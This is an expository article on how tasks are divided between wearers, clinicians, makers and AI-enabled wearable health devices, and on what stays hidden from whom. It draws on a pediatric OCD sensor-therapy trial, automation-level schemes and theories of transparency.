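# Who decides in an AI-enabled wearable health device: hidden machine agency and unclear task allocation

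## What these devices do, and what is unclear about them

A wearable health device is an electronic device carried on or in the body to measure a bodily process, treat an illness, or both. Examples include fitness watches, wristbands, insulin pumps and adhesive patches that record the heart's electrical activity (the electrocardiogram, or ECG). Implants such as cardiac pacemakers also count if "wearable" is used slightly loosely, and they are the oldest of these devices that act without anyone approving each action. Engineers use the term "cyber-physical system" for a system in which software senses and influences a physical process. In an AI-enabled device, part of that software is usually a model trained on data by the device's maker (the company that designs, sells and updates it).

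For an AI-enabled wearable health device to be useful, someone or something has to sense a signal, interpret it, decide what to do and do it. Task allocation is the division of this work among the device, wearer, clinician and maker. This division is much harder to see in a device that interprets its own readings and responds to them than in a glass thermometer, which shows a temperature while a person does the rest.

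### The wristband case

*Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility* (Kropp and Renner, 2026) illustrates the problem with a child called Noah. Noah learned to wash his hands carefully early in the COVID-19 pandemic, and over the following years the habit grew into obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), an illness in which distressing thoughts keep returning and the patient performs rituals to relieve them. When he finally gets therapy, his family can join a study of a "smart wristband". The band measures skin conductance, which rises with sweating, and heart rate variability, which is how much the time between heartbeats varies. When his stress rises, the band gives him a gentle impulse so he can use the techniques he has learned before the urge to wash takes over. His therapists hope the band will provide support between the weekly 45-minute sessions. His father worries that the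 family will come to depend on a device whose workings nobody has fully validated.

Kropp and Renner generalize from this case, arguing that people often cannot tell which tasks the technical components of complex cyber-physical systems have taken over, or which decision-making models the systems use. In the short term, they expect bad calibration or flawed data to cause wrong diagnoses. In the long term, they expect a change in which behaviours count as compulsive.

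Noah is what Kropp and Renner call a "discussion example", not a real patient. His case condenses observations from research while protecting patients' data. Kropp and Renner also assert the opacity without measuring it. They did not ask wearers what they believed their devices were doing, or compare those beliefs with the software. The claim is plausible, but Noah's case can only illustrate it.

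### What the SSTeP-KiZ trial did

The observations behind the case come from SSTeP-KiZ, a project on sensor-assisted video therapy at the University Hospital Tübingen, where Renner works. Kropp and Renner refer to two research projects and cite two papers, but both papers concern the same trial of 20 patients. *Cognitive behavioral therapy for pediatric obsessive-compulsive disorder delivered via internet videoconferencing* (Klein, Alt and colleagues, 2024) reports the treatment and its results. *Acceptance of a sensor-based online psychotherapy for adolescents with obsessive-compulsive disorder (SSTeP-KiZ)* (Alt, Klein and colleagues, 2025) reports what patients, parents and therapists thought of it.

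The patients were 12 to 18 years old. Noah, who was in kindergarten in early 2020 and starts therapy five years later, would be about nine. Each patient had 14 weekly video sessions at home with one of two therapists. The core of the treatment was exposure with response prevention, in which the patient faces whatever triggers the compulsion and holds back from the ritual until the tension subsides. The team added sensors because a therapist watching a small video picture can easily miss that a patient is looking away from the feared object or is much tenser than he appears.

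*Lessons learned from a multimodal sensor-based eHealth approach* (Klein, Hollmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest description of the equipment. A chest strap recorded the ECG, motion sensors on the wrists picked up repetitive movements such as hand washing, and eye-tracking glasses showed where the patient was looking. A tablet in a small backpack collected the data. The equipment did not measure skin conductance.

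The software also did not act on the patients the way Noah's wristband acts on him. The programs calculated heart rate and heart rate variability and displayed them on the therapist's screen, beside a picture of the patient's field of view, and the therapist decided what to make of them. One program, a questionnaire app, did try to influence the adolescents directly by rewarding completed forms with coins they could spend on clothes for an avatar. They still left 76.7% of the daily questionnaires unanswered.

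Even the display was unreliable. Therapists gave the statement that heart rate streaming had worked well an average rating of 2.75, on a scale from 1 (agreement) to 4 (disagreement). Technical problems delayed or stopped some sessions, and the team ended up evaluating the sensor data mainly after the sessions.

The patients improved a great deal. Their average score on the standard interview scale for childhood OCD (0 to 40, with a clinical cut-off of 16) fell from 24.35 to 11.30. By the criteria of Klein and colleagues, 15 of the 20 responded to treatment and 12 reached remission. But the trial had no control group and no follow-up, so it cannot show what the sensors contributed. Before it built the sensor system, the same group ran a randomised trial of home-based video therapy and found a large advantage over a waiting list (1.63 standard deviations). The therapy alone may well account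 for most of the improvement.

Alt and colleagues held five focus groups, which brought out reactions that the symptom scores do not capture. All 21 participants would recommend the treatment, but some of the adolescents felt "observed" at first, and one boy found that he could not act out his compulsions as openly as usual. A sensor can evidently change behaviour without any software acting on its readings, because the wearer knows that someone may be watching.

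The clinical results therefore do not apply to a band that detects stress and responds to it by itself. Such a band is plausible, though. Klein and colleagues mention another study in which researchers used a wrist sensor to recognise OCD episodes in adolescents' daily lives.

### From sensor to response

The wristband, the pacemaker and the insulin pump with a glucose sensor work in much the same way. A sensor picks up a signal and software cleans it. A model, which may be a simple rule, an equation or a trained network, turns the cleaned signal into a result. The software compares the result with a threshold, and the device then sends a message or acts on the body. Finally, a person responds or fails to respond.

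Primbs, Ilg and colleagues (2022), in *The SSTeP-KiZ System*, describe the early links for the Tübingen equipment. The chest strap measures the heart's voltage 250 times a second. Each heartbeat produces a tall spike, the R peak, and the software finds these peaks and measures the time between them, the RR interval. Heart rate follows directly:

heart rate (beats per minute) = 60,000 / RR interval (milliseconds)

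An interval of 800 milliseconds gives 75 beats per minute. For heart rate variability the team used, among other measures, the root mean square of successive differences (RMSSD):

RMSSD = √(mean of (next RR interval − current RR interval)²)

Four successive intervals between heartbeats of 800, 850, 790 and 840 milliseconds differ by 50, −60 and 50, which gives an RMSSD of about 54 milliseconds. Intervals of 800, 805, 798 and 803 milliseconds give an RMSSD of about 6 milliseconds, although the heart rate is nearly the same.

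The steps up to this point are arithmetic, but the next one is an interpretation. Primbs and colleagues read high variability as a sign that the patient is relaxed and low variability as a sign of stress. Physical activity also lowers variability, so running up the stairs can produce the same reading as fear. The team expected to correct for this with the motion sensors.

The time window the software uses for its calculations also matters. In one session, a boy with an obsession about fitness had to eat a bar of chocolate. His variability dropped when a parent left the room to fetch it, rose briefly just before he began eating, and dropped again as he ate. Klein and colleagues could not say whether the brief rise was relief or a measurement artefact, and they concluded that choosing the right time window was essential. They had the whole recording and could leave the question open, but a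 wristband must either give an impulse or not.

Noah's band seems to follow a different rule. In the vignette, it prompts him to use his coping strategies when variability is "high and regular", while consistently low variability indicates chronic tension. Primbs and colleagues, however, treat high variability as a sign of relaxation, and Renner co-authored both papers. The reasoning may be that a fairly calm child is best able to practise a strategy, or the wording may be a mistake. Noah could not tell which rule the band follows from the impulse on his wrist, because it would feel the same under either.

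The band also has to combine skin conductance and heart rate variability, two signals that can contradict each other, as Kropp and Renner point out. Someone then has to set the threshold. A more sensitive setting misses less distress but produces more impulses when nothing is wrong. The Tübingen therapists did not need a fixed threshold, because their screen showed a baseline from the start of each session and they judged the difference themselves. There is little to base an automatic band's threshold on, because comparative data for children are scarce.

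The last step falls to Noah, who has to notice the impulse, work out whether it fits the situation and make the mental effort of using his strategy. The impulse may come while he is playing sport, or because of a fault, which, as Kropp and Renner note, the band cannot detect by itself.

### Loops, rules and autonomy

Engineers distinguish open from closed loops. In a closed loop, the device measures the body, acts on it and measures again, without a person approving each action. A pacemaker works this way. An insulin pump that delivers a preset dose every hour runs in an open loop, because it does not adjust the dose to the wearer's measured blood sugar. In medicine, people also call a loop open when the device measures but a person has to act, as in the Tübingen trial. Noah's wristband is hard to classify because he is part of the loop. The device measures, prompts and measures again, but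 his stress falls only if he does something about it.

The device's rules may be fixed or learned. A fixed rule might trigger an impulse whenever variability stays below a certain value for five minutes. A learned rule comes from data, and either the maker trains it before sale and then freezes it, or the device keeps adjusting it during use. Kropp and Renner allow that Noah's band may have entirely determined thresholds or may adjust them through machine learning as he wears it. The difference matters a good deal to the family because, with a self-adjusting threshold, a reading that set off an impulse in March may not set one off in June. If the band's baseline is set from a few bad weeks, it may stop responding to the stress it is meant to detect.

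Closed-loop control and learning do not require each other. A pacemaker can close the loop with fixed rules, while a wristband with a sophisticated learned model may do no more than vibrate.

"Autonomy" causes more confusion than either of these terms. Following the engineer Panos Antsaklis (2020), Kropp and Renner use "automation" for carrying out predefined tasks and "autonomy" for a system's ability to reach certain goals by itself, under uncertainty and without human intervention. In philosophy, an autonomous person acts on their own reasons or values, but the engineering sense doesn't imply this. Even within engineering, automation and autonomy are hard to separate. Kropp and Renner write that a pacemaker intervenes autonomously, which is true in the sense that no one approves each pulse. But a pacemaker with fixed rules also carries out predefined tasks, which is automation by the same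 definitions.

### Grades of machine agency

Grading machine agency on a scale avoids some of this trouble. Machine agency here means a device's capacity to change what happens without a person choosing each step, and it implies no intentions. In 2002 work that Kropp and Renner draw on, the sociologists Werner Rammert and Ingo Schulz-Schaeffer distinguished five grades of it. Health devices can illustrate these grades as follows.

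| Grade | What the device does | Health device |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | Nothing, until a person operates it | Blood pressure monitor |
| Active | Runs by itself on a preset programme once a person has started it | Insulin pump with a preset hourly dose |
| Reactive | Changes its action when a sensor reading changes | Pacemaker that sends a pulse when a heartbeat fails to come |
| Interactive | Exchanges signals with other devices or people and adjusts to them | Insulin system that links a glucose sensor, a pump and the wearer's meal entries |
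| Transactive | Alters its own rules in the light of what it has measured | Wristband that adjusts its own warning threshold |

Kropp and Renner assign grades only to the blood pressure monitor and the wristband, and the other placements are open to argument. The grades are not settled either. Wilkenfeld, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Sensemaking, adaptation and agency in human-exoskeleton synchrony*, summarise a later version by Rammert that runs from passive tools such as hammers through semi-active, reactive and proactive machines to cooperative ones. Their examples include a vacuum cleaner, a thermostat, a simple customer-service chatbot and a smart home.

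Kropp and Renner contrast three devices. A blood pressure monitor is passive, and its user can switch it off. A pacemaker intervenes by itself when something goes wrong. A wristband that optimises its own warnings is already transactive, and controlling it takes the expertise of several parties. The order makes sense as a ranking of how hard it is to predict what a device will do next, but it does not rank what is at stake. The wristband ranks highest, yet it can only nudge a child, who can ignore it or take it off. The pacemaker may follow much simpler rules, but it acts directly on the heart and its wearer cannot remove it.

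It is more useful to ask who does which task with a particular device. In the Tübingen trial, the software calculated, the therapist interpreted and decided, and the patient did the exercise. With Noah's wristband, the judgement that he is under stress has moved from the therapist to the device, and it is not obvious whose judgement it now is. The model behind the impulse could be a threshold set by an engineer or a network trained on other people's data. Kropp and Renner leave both possibilities open. Noah can intervene by taking the band off. His therapist may be able to see the readings but not change the rule, while the maker may be able to change it for every wearer at once through a software update that none of them notices.

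## How a task is divided between a person and a device

Describing exactly how Noah's wristband differs from the Tübingen equipment requires breaking the task into steps and identifying whether the person or the device does each one.

A complete task allocation states who or what performs each step, under what conditions, and who can override the result. "The pump gives insulin" leaves out the conditions and who can override the pump. A much more complete version is "While the glucose sensor works, the pump's software sets the background dose within limits that the clinician entered, and the wearer can stop it." Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, call this division of tasks function allocation. It does not determine who is responsible for the outcome.

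### Fitts's lists

The research began with a 1951 report on air traffic control, edited by the American psychologist Paul Fitts, which compared people and machines in 11 statements. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reproduces them in full. According to the report, people were better at six things: detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, remembering large amounts of information for a long time, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. Machines were better at five: responding quickly and applying force smoothly, doing routine work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively (including calculation) and doing many things at once. Read literally, the list implies that an engineer should give each function to whichever side performs it better. It was later nicknamed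 MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at".

Fitts's 1951 list of human and machine strengths still fits a pacemaker quite well, because monitoring every heartbeat for years is repetitive work that needs a quick response. It fits a watch or an ECG patch less well. The list counted perceiving patterns and reasoning inductively, from examples to a general rule, as human strengths, but a network trained on thousands of labelled ECGs now does something very like both. Fitts and his co-authors had warned that they could not foresee what machines people would build, and in 1962 Fitts called the list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

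De Winter and Dodou defend the Fitts list as a scientific theory that explains how people usually divide work, not as a design manual. They argue that it captures the main regularity of automation, which is that people automate a function when a machine surpasses them at it. The weakness of this defence is that, unless someone measures performance independently, it is easy to conclude that the machine must have been better simply because the function was automated.

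Such measurements are hard to obtain. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to another automation researcher, recall a 1985 complaint that allocation methods assumed there was a lot of data on human performance under the conditions of each new design. For Noah's wristband, a designer would need to know how well the band, Noah and his father each recognise rising stress, and Kropp and Renner give no such figures. The list also has a single column for people, although a cardiologist and a sleeping wearer have very different abilities.

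### Four functions and ten steps

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do and acting. Each function can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, and the degree of automation can differ between functions in the same device.

For decisions they used a ten-step scale that Thomas Sheridan had helped to develop in the 1970s:

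| Step | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
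| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own rules call for it |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

The scale combines two things. Up to step 6, the steps differ in how much say the person has before anything happens. From step 7 to step 9, the computer acts without approval, and the steps differ only in what the person learns afterwards. This difference matters to a wearer because a pump that adjusts a dose by itself gives the wearer a chance to notice a mistake only if it displays the change.

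The scale also fits decisions better than it fits the other functions. With sensing, the degree of automation depends on, for example, whether a person starts each measurement or whether software discards poor readings before anyone sees them. Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to choose the degree of automation mainly by its effects on people, including workload, awareness of the situation and loss of skill, and secondarily by the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong action.

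The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes standards for electrical equipment, has a comparable scheme for medicine. Its technical report *Medical electrical equipment* (TR 60601-4-1, 2017) uses the term "degree of autonomy" and divides a device's work into monitoring, generating, selecting and executing. Deciding is thus split into generating options and selecting one. This distinction is useful for an insulin pump whose software calculates a dose but waits for the wearer to confirm it.

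The technical report describes three methods for grading a device (descriptive, binary and weighted) and links the grade to the maker's risk management. For equipment with more autonomy, it draws the maker's attention to the operator's situational awareness, reaction time and ability to detect a malfunction. This guidance is meant to help makers comply with an existing safety standard. The worked examples include a leg exoskeleton, surgical and radiotherapy equipment and an automated external defibrillator, but no watch, patch or insulin pump. The operator of these last three devices is often the patient, who may have no training and may be asleep.

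### Six devices in the scheme

The table below applies the four functions to typical products. Individual models differ, and the wristband is the hypothetical one from Noah's case.

| Device | Acquires information | Analyses it | Decides | Acts | What the public description often leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic blood pressure cuff | Device, when the wearer starts it | Device | Wearer or clinician | Wearer or clinician | The formula behind the two numbers |
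| Watch that flags an irregular rhythm | Device | Device | Device: whether to notify. Wearer: whether to seek help | Wearer, then clinician | Which readings the software discards, and when it is not checking |
| ECG patch with a monitoring service | Device | The service's software and technicians | Service: whether to alert. Clinician: what to do | Clinician | Which recordings a person looks at |
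| Pacemaker | Device | Device | Device, within the clinician's settings | Device | Which optional functions are on in a particular wearer |
| Automated insulin pump | Glucose sensor; wearer enters meals | Device | Device: background dose. Wearer: usually the meal dose | Device | How the software weighs its predictions |
| Self-adjusting wristband | Device | Device | Device: whether to prompt. Wearer: whether to respond | Device prompts; wearer uses the coping strategy | Who sets the threshold, how it changes and whether the therapist sees the readings |

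The blood pressure cuff, the simplest device here, estimates systolic and diastolic pressure from small pressure changes in the cuff rather than measuring them directly. The formula it uses is usually kept secret by the maker, so the wearer knows who does what but cannot check how the device gets its result. By contrast, a technician may read an ECG patch's recording using well-known medical criteria, but the wearer doesn't know whether one did.

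For several devices the "Decides" column needs two entries, because the decision to alert someone comes before the decision about what to do. With a watch, the software first decides by its own rules whether to notify the wearer, who never sees the episodes that fell just short of triggering a notification. That decision belongs near step 9 on the ten-step scale. The wearer then decides whether to seek help, and that decision alone would put the device lower, at step 4.

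The pacemaker shows that the scale assumes a single person. A clinician can read the device's stored record, so for the clinician it is at step 8. The wearer may feel nothing and have no way to query it, so for them it is close to step 10.

The maker hardly appears in the table, even though its engineers wrote or trained the rule in every row, because the four functions cover a task only from signal to response and leave out the earlier work of setting the rule. For a device with changeable software, a useful allocation also has to cover who sets the rule and who can change it.

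### The substitution objection

A more basic objection is that tables of this kind misdescribe automation. In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, Dekker and Woods (2002) argue that dividing tasks by "who does what" treats the machine as a substitute that takes over one piece of work and leaves the rest unchanged. In their view, the real effects of automation are qualitative, because it transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. They propose asking instead how to make people and automation get along together.

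Noah's case supports them. No therapist was watching his stress between sessions, so the wristband creates new jobs rather than taking over an existing one, beginning with Noah's own work of responding to the impulses. Kropp and Renner point out that his family would also learn from the timing of the impulses which situations are hardest for him. If they began to avoid those situations, they would strengthen the anxiety that the therapy is meant to reduce. No cell in the table would show this, even though the band would be working as its maker intended.

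Part of the objection was already in the literature that Dekker and Woods attacked. De Winter and Dodou found that the 1951 report warned against assuming that people can monitor a complex machine and take over when it fails. It also warned that pilots who rely on an autopilot may lose their manual control skills, the kind of problem that Bainbridge (1983) later made famous in *Ironies of Automation*. Parasuraman and colleagues also wrote that automation changes human activity and does not just replace it.

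De Winter and Dodou argue that the critics' alternative, theories of cooperation between people and machines, is hard to test and provides no explicit answer on whether to automate a particular function. They also cite the researcher Gavan Lintern, who replied that nobody who wants to work with engineers can seriously give up on allocation.

The scheme is a poor way to predict what will happen when a maker moves one function from a person to a device, since the other functions will change too. It is still useful as a description, because understanding how a wearer and an insulin pump work together requires knowing which of them sets the meal dose. Someone should therefore draw up the table twice, once from the design and again after people have lived with the device for some months, with the new tasks added. *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) takes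 a compatible position, that allocation should cover cooperation and ethics as well as actions, and that a good method should show the trade-offs between alternative divisions of the work.

### How an allocation becomes unclear

Sometimes nobody has stated who does which part of a task. The description of Noah's wristband, for instance, does not identify who chose its threshold. Even advertising that contains nothing false can leave the division unclear. "Round-the-clock monitoring" could mean that a technician watches a screen all night, or that a clinician reads the software's output the following week. A wearer with chest pain would behave differently depending on which he believed.

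In other cases the allocation is clear for each mode, but the person is mistaken about which mode the device is in. This is called mode confusion, and it became a research subject through Nadine Sarter and David Woods's studies of airline cockpits. A flight computer can change modes without a command from the pilot, for example on reaching a selected altitude. A pilot who misses the change expects the computer to do something it no longer does. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) proposes a breakdown of coordination between the operators and the automation as a third possible explanation for such problems, alongside too much automation and human error.

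Confusion about what a device is doing can last more than a day, as a shipping accident shows. In June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty was sailing from Bermuda to Boston when the cable to its satellite navigation antenna came loose. The receiver switched to estimating the ship's position from its speed and heading, and indicated the change in small letters on its display. The autopilot kept steering by these estimates, which ignored wind and current. The officers believed they still had satellite positions until the ship ran aground near Nantucket, more than a day later and about 17 nautical miles off course. In *On Your Watch*, Lützhöft and Dekker (2002) reconstruct the events from the crew's point of view and conclude that automation qualitatively changes human work, despite promises of fewer errors and less effort.

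A health device can stop doing part of its task without the wearer realizing it. An automated insulin pump that loses its sensor signal may return to a preset dose while the wearer assumes it is still adjusting the dose. On some watches, a battery-saving mode turns off background heart rhythm checks. The wearer then gets no rhythm notifications, which is also what happens when the heart is beating normally.

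Tasks can also be divided among several organisations, each of which knows only its own part. An ECG patch may involve a maker, a monitoring service, a clinic and the doctor who ordered the test. If the clinic expects a telephone call about a dangerous rhythm and the service expects the clinic to check a web page, both can follow their procedures and the wearer still gets no help. Software adds parties that are even harder to identify. Kropp and Renner suggest that the programming of Noah's band could come partly from software libraries with restrictions unknown to the researchers. *Function allocation in complex systems* proposes making allocation a concern of everyone who commissions, sponsors, designs, implements or uses a system. For wearables, this would mean that one of these parties keeps a full list of who does what, including each handover between organisations.

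Finally, a software update can change how tasks are divided while the device looks the same. A new version might let a pump give correction doses that the wearer used to work out, or let software close cases that a technician used to review. Mode changes are part of the design, and a wearer can learn them from the manual, but an update can make the manual wrong. A self-adjusting device such as Noah's band raises a slightly different problem, because its rule changes while the division of tasks may stay the same.

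### How far current systems go from monitoring to action

Ragusa, Guiducci and Cavallo (2027) assessed how much of the task developers have handed over to devices that monitor patients at home. For *From AI-Enabled Remote Patient Monitoring Toward Agentic Robotics*, a review accepted for publication next year, they searched three databases for papers from 2018 to April 2026 and classified 93 systems, ranging from wearable sensors and telemonitoring platforms to care robots. They graded each system by how closely it connects its conclusions to a decision and an action, and separately by its maturity, from a concept on paper to sustained use in real care.

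| Level | What the system does | Systems | In sustained use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | Senses, predicts or passes on data, without supporting a decision | 4 | 0 |
| A1 | Analyses, alerts or recommends; people keep authority over care | 67 | 4 |
| A2 | Proposes, prepares or triggers an action that a person must authorise or supervise | 14 | 0 |
| A3 | Acts without immediate confirmation, within set limits | 8 | 0 |

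Most of the systems (72.0%) only give advice, and fewer than a quarter (23.7%) do more than that. The four systems in sustained use monitor cancer symptoms, chronic heart failure, lung function after a transplant, and older people in assisted living. More than half of all the systems were still prototypes or laboratory tests.

Systems did not gain more authority as their models improved. In 2021–2023, the number using machine learning for prediction rose to 8 of 22, but 19 of the 22 were still at A1. The share at A2 or A3 showed no clear trend, going from 25.9% in 2018–2020 to 13.6% in 2021–2023 and 27.3% after that. Ragusa and colleagues point out that a simple rule-based system that triggers an action has more of the agency they were looking for than a sophisticated predictor whose output only appears on a dashboard.

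The empty cells at A2 and A3 reflect the review's finding that no system acting by itself has reached sustained use. This finding applies to the literature the review covers, on remote monitoring, assisted living and care robots, and not to wearable health devices in general. Pacemakers and automated insulin pumps fall outside that scope, but they act within set limits without immediate confirmation and are in routine use, so they meet the review's own definitions of A3 and sustained deployment. The review also counts published systems, which gives little indication of how many patients use each kind.

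Level A1 is also very broad. It would include both the Tübingen screen, which showed the therapist the heart rate throughout, and a watch that alerts the wearer only when its software detects a reason to. Noah's band is even harder to classify. It is A1 if its impulse counts as information, and therefore as an alert, but A3 if the impulse is part of the treatment, because the band is then carrying out care without confirmation.

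Ragusa and colleagues also looked for governance arrangements, such as human oversight, a way to override the system or a record for later checking. In 24 of the 93 papers they found none, or too little information to tell. This was the case for 20 of 67 systems at A1, 1 of 14 at A2 and 2 of 8 at A3. The A2 figure may be low because a system that waits for authorisation is hard to describe without saying who authorises it. The reviewers treat these figures as a gap in reporting, not as proof that the safeguards were missing. Even so, in these papers developers are explaining their own systems to other specialists, and a wearer usually has much less information.

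## Opacity: what is hidden, from whom and why

A wearer, a therapist and an engineer at the manufacturer each lack different information about the same device. Calling Noah's wristband "opaque" therefore means little unless one specifies what is hidden and from whom.

*Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (Creel, 2020) quotes the philosopher Paul Humphreys's 2009 definition of opacity. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all the elements of the process that matter for knowledge of it. By this definition, the wristband can be opaque to Noah and clear to the engineer who set its threshold. It can also become opaque to the therapist once the band adjusts that threshold.

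Taken strictly, the definition makes nearly every device opaque to nearly everyone, because few people know everything relevant about a device that contains software. In practice, the important questions are which information a person lacks and what they need it for. Noah's father wants to know whether the band is reliable at school, while a repair engineer wants to know why a particular band vibrates at random.

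Greif points out in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that "opacity" can refer either to a property of an AI system or to the situation of the people who deal with it. Humphreys's definition is of the second kind, which suits wearables better because many different people depend on each device.

### Secrecy, lack of training and scale

In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy, lack of technical knowledge, and the scale and complexity of learned models. All three could affect Noah's wristband.

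Secrecy is the simplest kind of opacity. The maker may keep the formula for the threshold secret so that competitors cannot copy it. A competitor's engineer might understand the formula at a glance if she could see it. *Current state of Food and Drug Administration-approved artificial intelligence/machine learning medical devices* (Loganathan, Friedman and colleagues, 2026) reports that many makers withhold details of their algorithms as intellectual property.

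Suppose the maker publishes the whole program. Noah's father can download it, but he cannot read code, so publishing it does not help him. He needs someone to explain it to him, preferably someone the maker does not pay.

If the band uses a large network trained on thousands of wearers, the network's scale may prevent even the band's engineers from explaining a particular impulse in terms that make sense to people. Burrell attributes this to a mismatch between machine learning, which optimises mathematically over a great many variables at once, and the way people reason.

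Each source of opacity needs a different remedy. A law or a contract can end secrecy, and an independent expert can make up for a family's lack of training. Neither helps much when the model's scale makes it opaque. In that case, the maker would have to choose a simpler model or rely on extensive testing. The sources can also overlap, since a secret network may still be hard to understand after its maker discloses it. A maker may also blame complexity when it does not want to publish.

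### The algorithm, the code and the run

Creel leaves out secrecy and lack of training and considers only the opacity that troubles skilled people. She asks what exactly they cannot see, and distinguishes three kinds of transparency:

- Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out. For the wristband, this could be the rule "give an impulse if heart rate variability stays below half its baseline for five minutes".
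- Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm.
- Run transparency is knowing what the program did on one occasion, with its actual hardware and data.

Knowing the rule is not enough, because a sensor error can change the result while the rule stays the same. Intervals of 800, 805, 798 and 803 milliseconds between heartbeats give a variability (RMSSD) of about 6 milliseconds, which suggests stress. If the sensor misses one beat, the software may merge the two middle intervals into one of 1,603 milliseconds. The RMSSD then jumps to about 800 milliseconds, and a tense child appears very relaxed. Whether this error affects Noah depends on whether the code discards implausible intervals, and finding out whether it happened on Tuesday at three o'clock requires a record from that afternoon.

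Failures of this kind occur in authorised devices. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) lists recalls of medical devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). After a partial electrical reset, one product could no longer detect and report slow heart rhythms and pauses, a fault that a doctor who had studied its algorithm would have had no reason to suspect.

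Creel argues that each kind of transparency can exist without the other two. Noah's therapist might receive a log of every impulse and the readings behind it without knowing the rule, while his father might know the rule but have no log. The log is probably more useful for the therapy, because it would show what was happening when Noah became tense.

A log also addresses Humphreys's worry that computers work too fast for people to follow. Creel replies that this is true of even the simplest calculation, and that people can examine the calculation afterwards using the code and the records of the run. If a wristband keeps no records, people can't examine its calculations this way.

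A learned model involves at least two algorithms: the procedure that trains the network and the rule the network learns. Engineers usually understand the training procedure. They can also, in principle, follow a given input through thousands of artificial neurons and predict the output. But as Creel points out, they may still not know why that pattern produced that result or how much each neuron contributed, so they can trace every step without understanding the rule.

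### Two meanings of "transparent"

The word "transparent" has two meanings that can conflict. Wheeler, in *Between Transparency and Intrusion in Smart Machines*, calls a device transparent in the "open-to-understanding" sense if someone knows precisely how it works inside. In the other sense, which he takes from philosophers such as Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, a tool is transparent when a skilled user stops noticing it. A carpenter whose work is going well thinks about the job and hardly about the hammer, and a blind person who is used to a cane feels the pavement through it.

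A device can be transparent because its user understands how it works or because she stops noticing it, and it can have either kind of transparency without the other. A technician may fully understand a tool that still takes all her attention, and a patient may forget for weeks about a pacemaker whose workings she could not describe.

Designers often regard it as a success when people stop noticing their product. Wheeler mentions the North Sense, a device attached to the body that vibrates gently when the wearer faces magnetic north. Some users' reports suggest that they stop noticing the vibration but keep using the information. Noah's band also communicates by a gentle impulse on the skin.

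Wheeler points out that deep learning networks (networks with many layers) sometimes classify things differently from people. He cites a 2013 experiment by Christian Szegedy and colleagues, in which a network that had learned to recognise cars failed on pictures of cars that the researchers had altered too slightly for people to see. He worries that users who no longer notice a device with such a network may act on a classification they would have rejected on reflection. His example is an imaginary supermarket trolley that uses colours to mark products as healthy or unhealthy. The shopper follows the colours without thinking and buys the wrong snacks.

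Something similar could happen to Noah if his band wrongly classified excitement before a football match as distress. In the first week he might wonder why it had gone off. After six months he might start his coping strategy out of habit, without registering that the band had produced a result he could question. He would then have no mistake to report to his therapist.

This argument shows that the problem can occur, but not how often it does, because Szegedy's team made the misleading pictures on purpose and the trolley is hypothetical. The worry is also less serious for the wristband, which works only if Noah notices it, than for an insulin pump that changes a background dose while its wearer is thinking about something else.

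A device that constantly demanded attention would be unbearable, so Wheeler suggests that smart devices should work like road signs, which drivers notice without having to stop driving. As evidence, he describes a shopping trolley attachment that Kalnikaitė and colleagues tested in 2013. Its lights showed how far a product had travelled, and a small face showed how the shopper's choices compared with other people's. Shoppers said it did not disturb them, though it slowed them down. They scanned more alternatives when the face was neutral or unhappy.

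Wheeler concludes that the shoppers could assess the device critically. That is a generous reading, because they were checking other products, which suggests they believed what the device showed them. Wheeler himself calls his proposal speculative.

### Not knowing the rule and not knowing who does what

Kropp and Renner's complaint combines two kinds of opacity that can occur separately. Opacity of the model means not knowing how a device's rule or network turns data into a result. Opacity of the allocation means not knowing which person, organisation or piece of software does which part of the task. The table shows the four possible combinations from the wearer's point of view.

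| | Wearer knows who does what | Wearer does not know who does what |
|---|---|---|
| **Wearer knows the rule** | Watch alarm that the wearer has set to sound above 150 beats per minute | ECG patch whose recordings technicians judge by published criteria, with no information on whether or when they look |
| **Wearer does not know the rule** | Blood pressure cuff with a secret formula, which the wearer starts and reads herself | Self-adjusting wristband that may or may not send its readings to a therapist |

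The wearer of the cuff knows that she has to call a doctor herself, but the wearer of the patch may stay at home waiting for a phone call that nobody will make.

Burrell's three sources explain the opacity of the model well, but the allocation of tasks is often unclear simply because nobody thought to tell the wearer. Whether Noah's therapist looks at his readings at weekends need not be secret, technical or complicated, and one sentence in a leaflet could settle it. Telling the wearer is harder when software chooses which recordings a technician sees, because the allocation then depends on the model. A wearer cannot work out whether a person read his recording without knowing how the software rated it.

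Some researchers deliberately hide whether a person or a machine is doing a task. In a "Wizard of Oz" experiment, participants believe they are using an autonomous system, but a hidden person produces its replies. Wheeler describes a 2020 experiment of this kind by Reicherts and Rogers, in which a supposed conversational assistant helped people choose charts for their data. A participant could understand every suggestion and the reasons for it while wrongly believing that software had made it.

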